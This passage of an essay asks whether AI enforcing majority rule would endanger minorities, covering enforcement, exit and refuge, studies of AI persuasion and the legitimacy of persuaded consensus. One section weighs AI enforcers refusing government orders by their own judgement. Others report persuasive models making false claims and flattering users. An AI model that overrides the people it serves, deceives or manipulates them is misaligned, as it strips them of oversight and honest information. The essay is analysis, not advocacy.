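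Strict enforcement may also get bad laws repealed. President Ulysses Grant said in his 1869 inaugural address that he knew of no better method. Another reader of Schneier's blog made the same point about American speed limits, which survive partly because most drivers ignore them. In *Automated Regulatory Enforcement*, Van Doren calls strict laws with limited enforcement "optimal hypocrisy", because the law on paper satisfies the activists who wanted it.

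The experiment Van Doren was reviewing, by Oliver Browne and colleagues (2023), gives Grant some support. Fresno, California, restricted when households could water their gardens, and the researchers used smart meters to detect breaches automatically in some homes. The share of households fined rose from 0.1 per cent to 14 per cent, complaints rose about twelvefold, and the city cancelled the automated fines. Prevention can provoke the same reaction if people notice it. In the 1970s American regulators briefly required cars that wouldn't start until the driver fastened a seatbelt, and Rich describes how public anger led Congress to forbid the requirement.

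Both reversals involved rules that inconvenienced ordinary voters. Grant's method is much less likely to work against a law that only a minority wants to break. Most heterosexual voters would hardly have noticed a perfectly enforced ban on sex between men. A ban on assisted dying falls in between, since anyone may eventually want help to die, but few voters want it at any given time.

### Could an AI refuse instead?

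An AI that replaced police officers could refuse orders, as officers can. In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic compares the model to a soldier who won't fire on peaceful protesters, and instructs it to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. Current refusals are inconsistent, as Hussain's tests of ChatGPT on surveillance tasks showed, but developers may improve them.

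Machines would lack the variety of human officials. If each of 1,000 officers independently had a 1 per cent chance of exposing an abusive order, someone would almost certainly expose it. A thousand copies of one model would tend to reach the same decision, so the chance of exposure might be close to 1 per cent. But if one copy refused an order, the others probably would too, and the government might have no other force to send. It would then have to retrain or replace the model, which could take much less time than recruiting a new police force.

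It is also unclear which orders the AI should refuse. If it refused only unlawful ones, it would enforce the assisted-dying ban, which the majority passed by lawful means. Refusing abusive orders as well would require a standard of abuse that the current majority couldn't simply rewrite. Whoever set that standard, whether a developer, a court or an earlier majority, would have a veto over today's voters. An AI that served only the majority could not have such a standard, because it would drop any limit that most people no longer wanted. The value of a veto also depends on the judgement of whoever sets it, since people can refuse for bad reasons, as Charleston's postmaster did when he held back pamphlets against slavery.

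A country could instead automate detection and leave convictions to human juries. The minority could then still block punishment as long as enough people opposed the law. But juries wouldn't help where software prevents the illegal act, because if pharmacy software never releases the drugs, there is no case to decide.

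## Leaving, refuge and the survival of minority communities

People who can neither break a law nor persuade their neighbours to change it can sometimes leave. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman argued that when a firm, an organisation or a state gets worse, its members can leave, which he called exit, or complain and try to change it, which he called voice.

Exit can strengthen voice, because a manager has more reason to listen to a customer who might leave. It can also weaken voice, as Hirschman saw in Nigeria, where the railways stayed bad despite competition from lorries. The customers who cared most about good service had switched to lorries, and the railways could manage without them because the state covered the losses. Loyalty matters in Hirschman's theory because it delays people's departure long enough for them to complain first.

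Hirschman noticed that Latin American rulers had long encouraged their opponents to go into exile. A settled majority could gain from the same policy. Suppose the country that bans assisted dying has 100 voters, 60 for the ban and 40 against, and 12 of the 60 would change their minds over the next twenty years. If everyone stays, opponents reach 52 and can repeal the ban. If five of the original 40 emigrate first, the ban survives by 48 votes to 47. The real effect might be larger, since fewer opponents would be left to persuade others.

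### East Germany in 1989

For most of its history, East Germany fitted the pessimistic half of the theory. More than two and a half million people left for the West before the government built the Berlin Wall in 1961, and many likely protesters were among them. Poles and Hungarians who hated their governments had no equivalent of West Germany to move to, and they rebelled more often. After 1961, East Germany still expelled some dissident writers and let West Germany buy the freedom of more than 30,000 political prisoners.

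In September 1989 Hungary let East Germans cross its border into Austria, and tens of thousands left that way within weeks. *Exit, Voice, and the Fate of the German Democratic Republic* (Hirschman, 1993) describes how this flight and mass demonstrations combined to bring the government down, although the theory implied that departures would weaken the opposition at home. People who had stayed behind saw the departing crowds on West German television; they would have learned much less if people had left quietly.

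In Leipzig, some demonstrators chanted "We want out" and others "We're staying here". By early September the two groups were marching separately. Activists later told Hirschman that "We're staying here" meant both that they were staying although they didn't like it and that the government would not get rid of them. Detlef Pollack, a Leipzig sociologist who followed the events closely, pointed out that the events contradicted Hirschman's theory insofar as it treated exit and voice as rivals.

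Emigration can encourage protest and weaken it at the same time. Pfaff (2006) argues in *Exit-Voice Dynamics and the Collapse of East Germany* that departures show everyone how unhappy people are, but also break up the groups of friends from which protests grow. In earlier work with Hyojoung Kim, he found that protest rose with emigration up to a point and then fell.

East Germany was unusual because anyone who got out received citizenship in a richer country with the same language. Its government also needed the workers it was losing. If AI could do the work of departing doctors and engineers, a threat to leave would put much less pressure on a government, and a majority might be glad to see its opponents go.

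### What refuges have done for dissent

When Louis XIV outlawed Protestant worship in France in 1685, he also forbade ordinary Protestants to leave, and courts could send men caught at the border to the galleys. Perhaps 150,000 to 200,000 Huguenots, as French Protestants were called, escaped anyway. The philosopher Pierre Bayle, who had already moved to Rotterdam and whose brother died in a French prison, published a defence of religious toleration there. From the 1720s, a seminary in Lausanne, Switzerland, trained pastors who returned to France to serve secret congregations. The French authorities hanged some of these pastors, but the congregations were still meeting in 1787, when the crown gave Protestants legal recognition. Refuge abroad had kept Protestant worship going inside France for a century, until official opinion changed.

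Canada protected fugitive slaves from the U.S. Fugitive Slave Act of 1850, and by a common estimate about 30,000 reached Canada before the Civil War. Once there, they could describe slavery under their own names. Henry Bibb, who had escaped from Kentucky, started the newspaper *Voice of the Fugitive* in 1851, and a Boston publisher brought out a book of interviews with more than a hundred fugitives in 1856.

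Some refuges save people without influencing anyone else. James C. Scott argued in *The Art of Not Being Governed* (2009) that many hill peoples of Southeast Asia descend from people who fled the taxes, conscription and slavery of the valley kingdoms. They lived in scattered settlements and grew root crops, which armies couldn't easily find and seize. Some historians think he exaggerates how many of their ancestors fled. Even on his account, the hill peoples did little to change the minds of valley rulers, and he thinks the hills largely stopped being a refuge after about 1950, when roads and aircraft let states reach them.

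Ireland is a better test of what an elected majority would do about refuge. In 1983 two-thirds of voters wrote a ban on abortion into the constitution, and thousands of Irish women a year went to England for abortions. In 1992 the government obtained a court order to stop a 14-year-old rape victim from making the journey. After a public outcry the Supreme Court lifted the order, and that November, with the ban still in force, about 62 per cent of voters approved an amendment protecting the freedom to travel. In 2018 two-thirds voted to repeal the ban.

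Irish voters knew that women were travelling abroad to evade the country's abortion ban and chose to let them, which is evidence against the assumption that a majority able to close a refuge would do so. It is harder to judge whether the journeys hastened repeal. They gave campaigners stories to tell, but may also have prolonged the ban by sparing Ireland most of its consequences.

### A better life next door

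A foreign country can also influence people who never go there, by showing them that another way of living works. In a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan explains the loss of faith among Soviet party members this way. Senior officials, he writes, were especially likely to see foreign prosperity firsthand, and this was probably the main reason new leaders so often moderated their predecessors' policies.

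Cutting off all contact, as North Korea and communist Albania did, would have protected officials from such comparisons. But a closed country can't borrow ideas, so it falls behind and eventually risks defeat by its neighbours. Caplan concludes that governments of this kind would be much more stable if there were no freer countries to compare them with. AI might weaken the dilemma even if freer countries remained, because a closed country whose AI systems could do good research would need foreign ideas less.

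Exposure to a richer neighbour doesn't always make people discontented. In *Opium for the Masses*, Holger Lutz Kern and Jens Hainmueller (2009) compared East Germans who could receive West German television with those around Dresden, who could not. Those who could receive it were, if anything, more satisfied with their government, possibly because the entertainment made life in East Germany more bearable.

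Caplan's mechanism also applies better to a poor dictatorship than to a rich democracy. He accepts that authoritarian governments have little to fear from foreign comparisons if they keep their citizens reasonably prosperous. The country with the assisted-dying ban might be as rich as Switzerland, and its voters could learn that they were mistaken only by looking at how people die in Switzerland, which few tourists do.

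### How AI could close the way out

The Huguenots escaped largely because guards could not recognise Protestants. If a fugitive must pass ten posts, and each has an independent one in ten chance of spotting them, about 35 per cent of fugitives get through. If face recognition raises the chance at each post to one in two, only about one in a thousand gets through.

Better identification also makes it possible to stop just a few people from leaving a country. East Germany had to wall in everyone because it couldn't tell who would come back. If a majority banned assisted dying, an AI serving that majority could use medical records to stop only the patients travelling to Zurich for an assisted death. Other voters could still go on holiday and wouldn't notice the restriction. The AI might let healthy opponents of the ban emigrate for good, since they would no longer vote in the country.

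Police can already search for people in places where different laws apply. Texas bans nearly all abortions. According to the news site 404 Media, in May 2025 a Texas officer used number-plate cameras across the United States, including in states where abortion is legal, to search for a woman who had had an abortion. The sheriff said her family was worried about her safety.

Leaving a country helps a minority only if the rules are different elsewhere. If 195 countries each have an independent 2 per cent chance of permitting some unpopular practice, there is a 98 per cent chance that at least one permits it. If they all rely on four AI models, and the rules built into each model have the same 2 per cent chance of permitting it, that falls to about 8 per cent. This calculation exaggerates the danger if governments can give the same model different instructions, but they may not be able to change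 every rule that its developer built in.

Under a single world authority, people harmed by its policies could not "vote with their feet", as the Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* puts it, because they would have nowhere to go. Forethought adds that an AI-backed institution with no serious rivals could, with little effort, stop anyone from leaving even for uninhabited parts of space. But refuge could also disappear while nearly 200 countries still existed, if the majority in each of them wanted the same thing.

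### Leaving without moving

People can leave a service or a culture without leaving the country. A user can switch AI assistants in a minute, and a believer can stop going to church, but both are still subject to the law. If someone in the assisted-dying country cancelled every AI service, the system would still read their medical records, and pharmacies would still refuse to release the drugs. If schools, banks and clinics all worked through the same system, refusing to use it could be as hard as emigrating.

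A whole community can also live apart inside the majority's territory. The Amish, a Protestant group in North America, reject cars and television and mostly educate their children for farm life. Wisconsin required children to attend school until 16, but Amish parents withdrew theirs after the eighth grade, at about 14, and the state prosecuted them. The U.S. Supreme Court sided with the parents in *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972). It found that the law would force the Amish either to give up their beliefs or to move somewhere more tolerant, and it refused to assume that such a place would always exist. The Court also warned against assuming that "today's majority" is right and the Amish wrong, and noted that isolated monks had preserved much of Western civilisation in the Middle Ages.

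The Amish have done well since and now number about 400,000. But the ruling protects only a narrow kind of minority. The U.S. Supreme Court relied on the group's religious faith and its record of nearly three centuries. It said that Henry David Thoreau, who withdrew to Walden Pond because he rejected the values of his time, would not have qualified, since his reasons were philosophical and personal. A new secular community trying the kind of experiment in living that Mill wanted would not qualify either, because it would lack both the religious faith and the long record.

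The exemption also came from judges who overrode an elected legislature. An AI that served the majority would let the Amish keep it for as long as most people found them harmless, which might be a long time, but it would probably tolerate less popular groups for less time.

### Dissenters inside the minority

An exemption protects a community from the majority, but it may leave some members unprotected from others in the community. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the problem of "minorities within minorities" and lists religious dissenters, sexual minorities, women and children among those at risk. Leaders who want an exemption also have a reason to exaggerate how united their group is.

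In the Wisconsin case only one of the children, Frieda Yoder, testified, and she agreed with her parents. The Court left open what should happen if a child wanted to stay at school. Justice William Douglas partly dissented because he thought the children's wishes mattered. Justice Byron White agreed with the result but found the case much closer than the main opinion did. His reason, according to Encyclopedia.com's *Wisconsin v. Yoder*, was that many Amish children later left the faith and had to make their way in the wider world.

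The political theorist Chandran Kukathas thinks the state should not interfere in such communities as long as people can leave them. He pictures a free society as an archipelago, a set of self-governing communities in a sea of mutual toleration. Fagan (2006), in *Challenging the Right of Exit ‘Remedy’*, explains that Kukathas considers the right to leave the individual's only fundamental right, and enough to prevent oppression. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he would therefore tolerate communities that keep children illiterate, enforce arranged marriages or deny their members conventional medicine.

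Kukathas's defence rests partly on doubting that everyone needs to examine their own way of life. *Illiberal groups in a liberal society* (Norton, 2021) recounts his example of a Muslim fisherman in Kelantan, Malaysia, who knows little of the world beyond his village but has friends, a family, pride in his skill and a religion that gives his life meaning. Kukathas suggests that such a man may have an interest in avoiding challenges to his beliefs. The argument is weaker for the fisherman's daughter if she wants a different life and has never learned to read.

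Fagan similarly objects that using a right to leave takes the ability to think and act against the culture that formed you, and he argues that some women have no effective way of doing so. Baccarini and Perhat hold in *Living According to Conscience* that people need the capability to leave as well as freedom from coercion when they try. Children are the hardest case because, as Halley observes in *Culture Constrains*, they absorb the culture they are raised in. Kukathas's reply seems adequate for an adult with some schooling, some money and relatives in the city, but those who most need to leave often have none of these.

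A right to leave protects people only if they have somewhere acceptable to go. A gay man can escape a strict religious village if there is a tolerant city nearby. If the majority outside shares the village's view and AI enforces it everywhere, the right to leave gives him little protection.

### Why refuges might stay open

Rival governments may keep some refuges open because they want skilled workers and enjoy embarrassing each other by taking in dissidents. Caplan also doubted that the first country to make a breakthrough in AI could keep it to itself long enough to subjugate the rest, because modern communications spread such knowledge quickly. But governments choose whom to admit, and a country that wants engineers may be less willing to take people who are old, ill or poor.

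Cheap personal AI could make it easier for minority communities to live apart from the majority. A model running on a village's own computers could teach children, translate foreign books and give basic medical and legal advice, so a few hundred people could do without many of the majority's institutions. The village would still need to buy its computers from someone, and the majority would have to leave it alone. In Bostrom and Cirkovic, Caplan acknowledges the argument that fax machines and photocopiers weakened communist rule by helping people learn about the outside world and organise. AI might likewise help a girl in a closed community learn about the outside world, unless the elders controlled it and used it to watch her.

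The same tools would make emigration easier by removing language barriers and letting people keep their jobs when they move. That is good for the emigrants, but in the assisted-dying example, the ban would survive if only about five in every 100 voters left, all of them opponents of the ban. Emigrants can keep arguing with the people they left behind, as Bayle and Bibb did, as long as their messages get through and the people at home are still open to persuasion.

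## How well AI persuades people who disagree

A majority that can persuade its opponents has less need to watch them, punish them or stop them leaving. The assisted-dying example assumed that an AI could persuade nearly all of the ban's opponents. In 2024 the evidence suggested that AI would be rather bad at this. In tests described in OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), talking to the model shifted Americans' party preferences only 65 per cent as much as talking to a human did, and a week later the effect was 0.8 per cent. AI has since become more persuasive than even very skilled humans, at least in writing, although most of the effect still fades.

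### AI against elite debaters

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 6,923 people held 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a statement about British policy from 0 to 100, chatted with a human or an AI without knowing which, and then rated their agreement again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about something non-political.

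The researchers gave the humans considerable help. They ran a tournament with 1,154 entrants and kept roughly the top tenth. They also hired 56 debaters and paid them to research the issues for about eight hours. All of the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. A third group were canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations. The best performers in these groups won up to £1,000. The table shows each group's average effect relative to the control group, in points on the 100-point scale.

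| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top tournament performers | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters, after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's effect was about 13 points, and slightly higher in the experiment with coached debaters. Those debaters had spent eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their past conversations. They improved by about one point, which could be chance. The best human, a coached debater, had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, 4 points below the AI average.

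AI did especially well with opponents. Among people who initially opposed the statement, 48 per cent supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to humans, depending on the group. AI's lead over humans was 8.7 points for someone who began less favourable than three-quarters of participants, but 3.7 points for someone who began more favourable than three-quarters. (People who already agree have less room to move, which may explain part of this.)

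At that rate, one conversation each would cut the 40 per cent who oppose the assisted-dying ban to about 21 per cent. This probably overstates the effect, because the debaters had picked the ten policy statements they expected to argue most persuasively. Someone who rates a statement at 45 also needs a much smaller push than someone who rates it at 5, and a person who opposes the ban after watching a parent die may be very hard to move.

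### Why AI was more persuasive

AI replies averaged 294 words and came almost instantly, while the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. A conversation with AI therefore contained about 37 fact-checkable claims, far more than a conversation with any human persuader. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of such claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness.

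To test this explanation, Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI's replies to roughly the debaters' length and delayed each one by about as long as a debater took to write. The number of claims fell to about 12 per conversation, and the AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Participants rated its arguments as weaker and said they learned less. Their ratings of how well the AI understood them also fell, but by only about half as much.

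The number of claims can't be the whole explanation. The slowed AI made 12 claims per conversation, and the coached debaters did as well with what their figures imply was fewer than five. The test also changed length and speed together, so their separate effects are unknown. But it suggests that a rule limiting AI to human pace would remove much of its advantage over a champion debater. Such a rule would protect a minority less than it seems, because the majority's AI could still argue with every opponent individually, about as well as a champion debater would.

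The claims did not have to be true to persuade people. The number of accurate claims predicted persuasiveness less well than the total number of claims, and participants were barely more likely to feel that their partner had lied when more of its claims were false. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of 76,977 people, found that telling models to rely on facts and evidence raised their average effect from 8.3 points to 10.6. The same instruction made some models less accurate, and for one version of GPT-4o the share of accurate claims fell from 78 per cent to 62.

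However, when the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The false claims seem to be mostly a by-product of making so many claims, so an AI that made only true ones might be almost as persuasive if it could find enough of them. In that case, a ban on lying would give a minority only limited protection.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion* tested several ways of tailoring arguments to people's views and backgrounds and found that, on average, they increased persuasion by less than half a point. Surveillance might therefore help a majority decide whom to talk to more than what to say. The same study estimated that combining the best model, instructions and training would produce an effect of 15.9 points overall and 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed.

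### How quickly the effect fades

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again, and 2,782 people from the three experiments on opinions rated the same statements a median of ten months after their conversations. Among these people, the effect of AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (plausible range 0.4 to 3.3), and the effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The researchers did not register this follow-up in advance.

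In the assisted-dying country, the majority would lose most of its converts within ten months if conversions fade as quickly as the average shift does. Of every 40 original opponents of the ban, 21 would still oppose it right after the conversation, and about 37 would oppose it ten months later.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion* reported that between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's persuasive effect remained after one month. At that rate of decline, almost nothing would remain after ten months, but in the later study 14 per cent did. The comparison is rough because the studies used different models and issues, but it suggests that most of the effect disappears within weeks or months and a small part lasts much longer.

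Other studies have followed participants for less time. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose to Democratic Societies* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) compared a chatbot that argued for immigration with a video of a teacher making a personal case for it. Both still had an effect after five weeks, and the researchers could not tell the two effects apart. The chatbot ran on a 2024 model, but the result is a reminder that cheap ways to persuade people existed before AI.

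In one small experiment, the persuasive effect did not fade. For *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had 53 people in Hong Kong, mostly in their early twenties, rate how immoral various acts were and then discuss some of them with a chatbot. When the chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0 on a nine-point scale, and two weeks later it was 6.8. This would matter a good deal if it held up, because the dispute over assisted dying is a moral one.

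But the chatbot always pushed people towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to drift that way anyway. Ratings of the comparison scenarios stayed about the same, but they averaged 5.4, which was already near the middle. Teng and colleagues report further checks that rule out drift as the explanation. Even so, a study of 53 people is too small to outweigh the much larger ones.

### From opinions to actions

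Changing someone's opinion is different from getting them to act on it. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models ask people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses, on subjects from nuclear weapons to the treatment of pigs. These conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another, compared with a chat about a neutral topic. One petition opposed facial recognition, so critics of surveillance could use the same methods.

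Giving people facts about the issue was the AI's most effective strategy for changing opinions but its least effective for getting signatures. The researchers found no correlation between the effects on opinions and on signing, although they compared only 15 conditions in one experiment and eight in the other, and the strategies in the second differed little in how many signatures they produced.

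Opinions changed mainly among people who had not already supported the cause, while signing rose mainly among people who had. A majority could therefore use AI both to soften its opponents' views, without making them active supporters, and to get its own side to vote, donate and sign petitions. The second use might entrench a ban even if no opponent changed their mind, because a majority of 60 per cent that always votes is hard to outvote.

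The effect on action may also be brief. In their fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave each participant a £1 bonus and had AI or professional canvassers ask them to donate some of it to Save the Children. AI raised donations by 21 pence per person and the canvassers by about 7 pence. When participants received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on what they gave.

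### Who would listen?

The participants in these experiments had agreed to take part, and most were paid. People who would refuse to discuss politics with an AI may be harder to persuade, and they may include many of the most committed dissenters. *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) involved four weekly conversations per person on subjects such as climate change, and only 814 of the 2,644 Italians who registered finished all four.

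People also like to hear that they are right. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people tried three AI systems: one that affirmed their views, one that challenged them and one that was neutral. Of these people, 55 per cent most wanted to keep talking to the one that affirmed their views. If dissenters can choose their own assistants, they may soon stop using an AI that keeps telling them they are wrong about assisted dying. A majority could prevent this by controlling the assistants that people need for work, school or medical care.

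Reaching people may matter more than arguing well. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that online messages differ far more in how many people see them than in how persuasive they are. The persuaders in their experiments were strangers to the participants. A friend, a priest or a family doctor might do better than a canvasser, and the experiments don't show whether AI would beat them.

Knowing what the AI is trying to do offers some protection. In past research, labelling a message as AI-written has not made it less persuasive. But *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that a chatbot was less persuasive when its intention to persuade was disclosed, and *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that a general warning before the conversation also helped. In a country whose AI openly serves the majority, everyone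 would have had that warning. It wouldn't protect them completely, since average agreement across the disclosure study's whole sample still rose from about 50 to 61 on a 100-point scale.

Opponents can also attack the persuader's reputation. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,144 Americans in which ChatGPT tried to talk people out of economic views that most economists reject. It was less persuasive when people believed it was politically biased. Opponents could easily accuse an AI that belonged to the 60 per cent of such bias.

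None of these experiments had a second AI argue the other side to the same person. This is a serious gap, because in a free country both sides would have good persuaders and some of their efforts might cancel out. The experiments most closely resemble conditions in a country where only the majority has such an AI, or where the companies that build the best models decide what those models argue for.

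### What daily conversations might add

The country in the example would have its AI talk to each opponent more than once. Suppose these conversations happen monthly, each one moves the opponent 12.9 points, and 60 per cent of the total shift fades before the next. The shift would settle at about 21 points just after each conversation and about 9 just before the next. With daily conversations, the same arithmetic gives more than 400 points on a 100-point scale. That is impossible, so later conversations must add less than the first, but no one has measured how much less. Hackenburg and colleagues list this among the questions for future research.

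The best evidence on regular contact concerns the belief that AI is conscious. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 British adults talk to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, about either personal matters or government policy. The researchers varied how much the AI tried to befriend people. After a month, belief that AI is conscious was 4.9 points higher among those who had talked to the friendlier versions than among those who had talked to the colder ones. In a separate group who had only one conversation, the difference was 0.9 points and not statistically significant.

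So repeated conversations can change a belief that a single conversation does not. The friendlier versions expressed emotions and claimed to have had experiences, which is a kind of evidence that they were conscious, and most people have thought less about machine consciousness than about end-of-life decisions for their parents. Over the month, people also came to enjoy the AI less but found it harder to give up. The friendlier versions' lead over the colder ones in how engaging people found them fell from 11 points to 4, while people's sadness at the thought of losing the AI grew.

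Regular use may also change whom people consult. In the three-week part of their study, with 1,364 participants, Ibrahim and colleagues found that users of a flattering AI became nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask friends and family. They were slightly less satisfied with the time they spent with other people than users of a neutral AI were, though they spent just as much. Dissenters often learn from friends that someone else agrees with them, so a habit of asking the AI first could keep them from finding out, even if the AI never argued for anything. But this AI won people's trust by agreeing with them, and it is unclear whether an AI that had to disagree with them could win it too.

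### What rulers would do with cheap persuasion

Even if AI could produce any pattern of opinion, those in charge might not choose agreement. Kunievsky (2025), in *Polarization by Design*, models this choice mathematically. In each period, a ruling elite wants one of two policies, and its preference can change with events. It can enact a policy only if at least half the public supports it. The elite gains H from enacting the policy it wants, and moving public support by x costs c(x). This cost rises more and more steeply with x because converting a few people is much easier than converting a whole country.

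Suppose that shifting a share x of the public costs c(x) = kx², where k falls as persuasion gets cheaper, and that H = 1. In the final period a ruler has no later periods to consider, so it will pay for a shift only if kx² is at most 1. The largest shift worth paying for is √(1/k), which is 20 percentage points if k is 25. A ruler who wants to repeal a ban that 60 per cent support needs to shift 10 per cent of the public. This costs 25 × 0.1² = 0.25, so the ruler pays for it. If 75 per cent support the ban, the shift would cost about 1.56, so the ruler does not attempt it.

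| k | Largest shift worth paying for | Smallest majority that a rival would leave alone |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 points | 60 per cent |
| 25 | 20 points | 70 per cent |
| 4 | 50 points | 100 per cent |
| 1 | 100 points | none |

At k = 4, the ruler can persuade half the country, enough to turn unanimous opposition into an even split. It can then win any majority it needs.

Kunievsky proves that a lone elite that expects to stay in power either leaves opinion where it is or moves it closer to an even split, rather than towards unanimity. Suppose again that k = 25, with 60 per cent of the public supporting the policy the elite wants now and an even chance that it will want the opposite next period. If the elite waits, it has a half chance of incurring a cost of 0.25, so its expected cost is 0.125. If it first moves support down to about 57 per cent, the expected cost of both steps together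 is 0.083. A divided public makes it easier for the elite to change course later, and lower persuasion costs make the elite move opinion towards an even split faster.

Rivals who alternate in power have a reason to avoid an even split, because it would let the next government reverse current policy at almost no cost. Today's government may therefore build a majority just large enough that its rival won't pay to overturn it. At k = 25, that majority is 70 per cent. Raising support from 60 to 70 per cent costs 0.25, which is worth paying in a two-period game if the government has more than a one in four chance of wanting the same policy next period (ignoring any discount for the future).

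As the table shows, a majority must be larger to be safe as persuasion gets cheaper, until at k = 4 only unanimity is safe. Below k = 4, a rival could afford to undo even unanimity. When persuasion is very cheap, Kunievsky's simulations of a long contest between two elites end near an even split, because neither side can lock in its gains.

The model therefore only partly supports the fear of uniform opinion. Near-unanimity is most attractive to rivals when persuasion is cheap enough to build a huge majority but too expensive for the other side to dismantle it. A lone ruler has no such motive and would stop at half, even if it were certain never to change its mind, because further converts would add nothing to its power.

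A majority-serving AI might go further, for a reason the model leaves out. Kunievsky's elites care only about policy, whereas the majority in the assisted-dying example would also like its neighbours to agree. If the majority values agreement for its own sake and persuasion takes almost no resources, the AI has a reason to keep persuading people after 60 per cent agree, and even after 95 per cent do.

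The model also assumes that opinion stays the same after a ruler changes it, until someone pays to change it again. The ten-month follow-up suggests that it doesn't, since only about a seventh of the AI's effect remained. A ruler with present technology would have to keep paying for persuasion to maintain a majority of 70 per cent, let alone 95. Unless repeated conversations have much more lasting effects than single ones, many of the people persuaded would return to their earlier views within a year of their last conversation with the AI.

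## When a consensus produced by persuasion is legitimate

Suppose the persuasion did last, and the AI cut opposition to the assisted-dying ban from 40 per cent to 5 without threatening anybody. It isn't obvious that the majority would have wronged the people it won over. Friends, priests and newspapers change people's minds all the time, and some of those people are grateful. Whether the majority wronged its converts depends largely on how the AI persuaded them.

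### Three tests

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas thought agreement legitimate when people reach it by exchanging reasons under fair conditions. Everyone with something relevant to say can take part and has an equal chance to speak, people mean what they say, and nobody pressures anyone to agree, so only the "unforced force of the better argument" decides the outcome. Habermas found an early version of this ideal in the salons of educated Europeans, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* notes that even they probably never lived up to it. He also distinguished trying to reach an understanding with someone from trying to get a result out of them. A salesman who says whatever will close the deal is after a result, even if every word is true.

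John Christman, an American philosopher who writes about autonomy, argues that, roughly, a value is a person's own if they would not feel alienated from it on learning how they came to hold it. He adds that the person must be capable of proper reflection, so approval given under the influence of drugs or brainwashing doesn't count.

Nora Ammann gives a third account in *The Value Change Problem*, a series of posts on the Alignment Forum, an AI safety research website. She argues that AI systems should neither change people's values illegitimately nor prevent legitimate changes. Legitimacy here depends on how far the person directs the change and can slow, stop or redirect it. In her examples, Daniel is bored by jazz but suspects he is missing something, so he goes to concerts until he loves it. Elsa comes to love jazz because a cult that venerates it subjects her to drugs and psychological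 pressure. Finley starts to love it after a recommendation algorithm suggests one jazz video after another, and Ammann thinks this case is unclear. She accepts that her test would forbid some good changes, such as making everyone in the world peaceful at the press of a button.

### Five ways to argue someone round

None of the three discussed the cases below, so the verdicts are interpretations.

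| What the AI does | Habermas: fair exchange of reasons | Christman: no alienation on learning the history | Ammann: control over the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives only true and balanced arguments | Mostly passes | Passes | Passes if people can end the conversation |
| Gives true but selected facts | Fails unless someone argues the other side | Depends on the person | Unclear |
| Makes false claims | Fails if it is lying | Usually fails | Fails |
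| Answers a dissenter who chose to consult it | Depends on what it tells them | Usually passes | Passes |
| Teaches children | Hard to apply | Passes too easily | Fails, as most schooling would |

Selected facts can mislead. In 2023 Dutch doctors reported about 9,000 cases of euthanasia, and the committees that review them found fault with five. An AI could describe those five in harrowing detail and never mention the others. A voter who later learned about the others might feel cheated, or might decide that five were enough, so Christman's test can have opposite results for two people who heard the same words. Habermas gives more weight to the setting. Few people object to a barrister selecting facts, for example, as long as the other side has a barrister too.

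False claims are harder to judge than they look, because persuasive models seem to make many of them by accident. Habermas required sincerity, and honest mistakes are compatible with fair discussion if somebody can catch them. A voter alone with an AI that makes dozens of claims in one conversation probably can't. Some lies also pass Christman's test. If a lie ended a father's contempt for his gay son, the father might later learn of the lie and be glad. His new attitude would be his own, though the liar might still have done wrong.

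A dissenter who freely consults an AI does well on Ammann's test, because she started the conversation and can stop it. But her freedom to ask does not affect the quality of the answers. The assistant may give her only selected facts, and if every good assistant serves the majority, she has little choice about that.

Children are the hardest case because they rarely choose their lessons. Nearly all schools would fail a strict test of self-direction, and Ammann says her account needs more work on education. Christman's test is too lenient here, because the more thoroughly a school shapes its pupils, the more likely they are to approve of it as adults. His requirement of proper reflection helps only if we can tell whether the school has damaged their ability to reflect. The philosopher Joel Feinberg, writing partly about the Amish school case, proposed that children have a right to an open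 future, which adults violate by closing off choices before the child is old enough to make them. On that view, an AI may teach children why most people support the ban, but may not make the alternative unthinkable to them.

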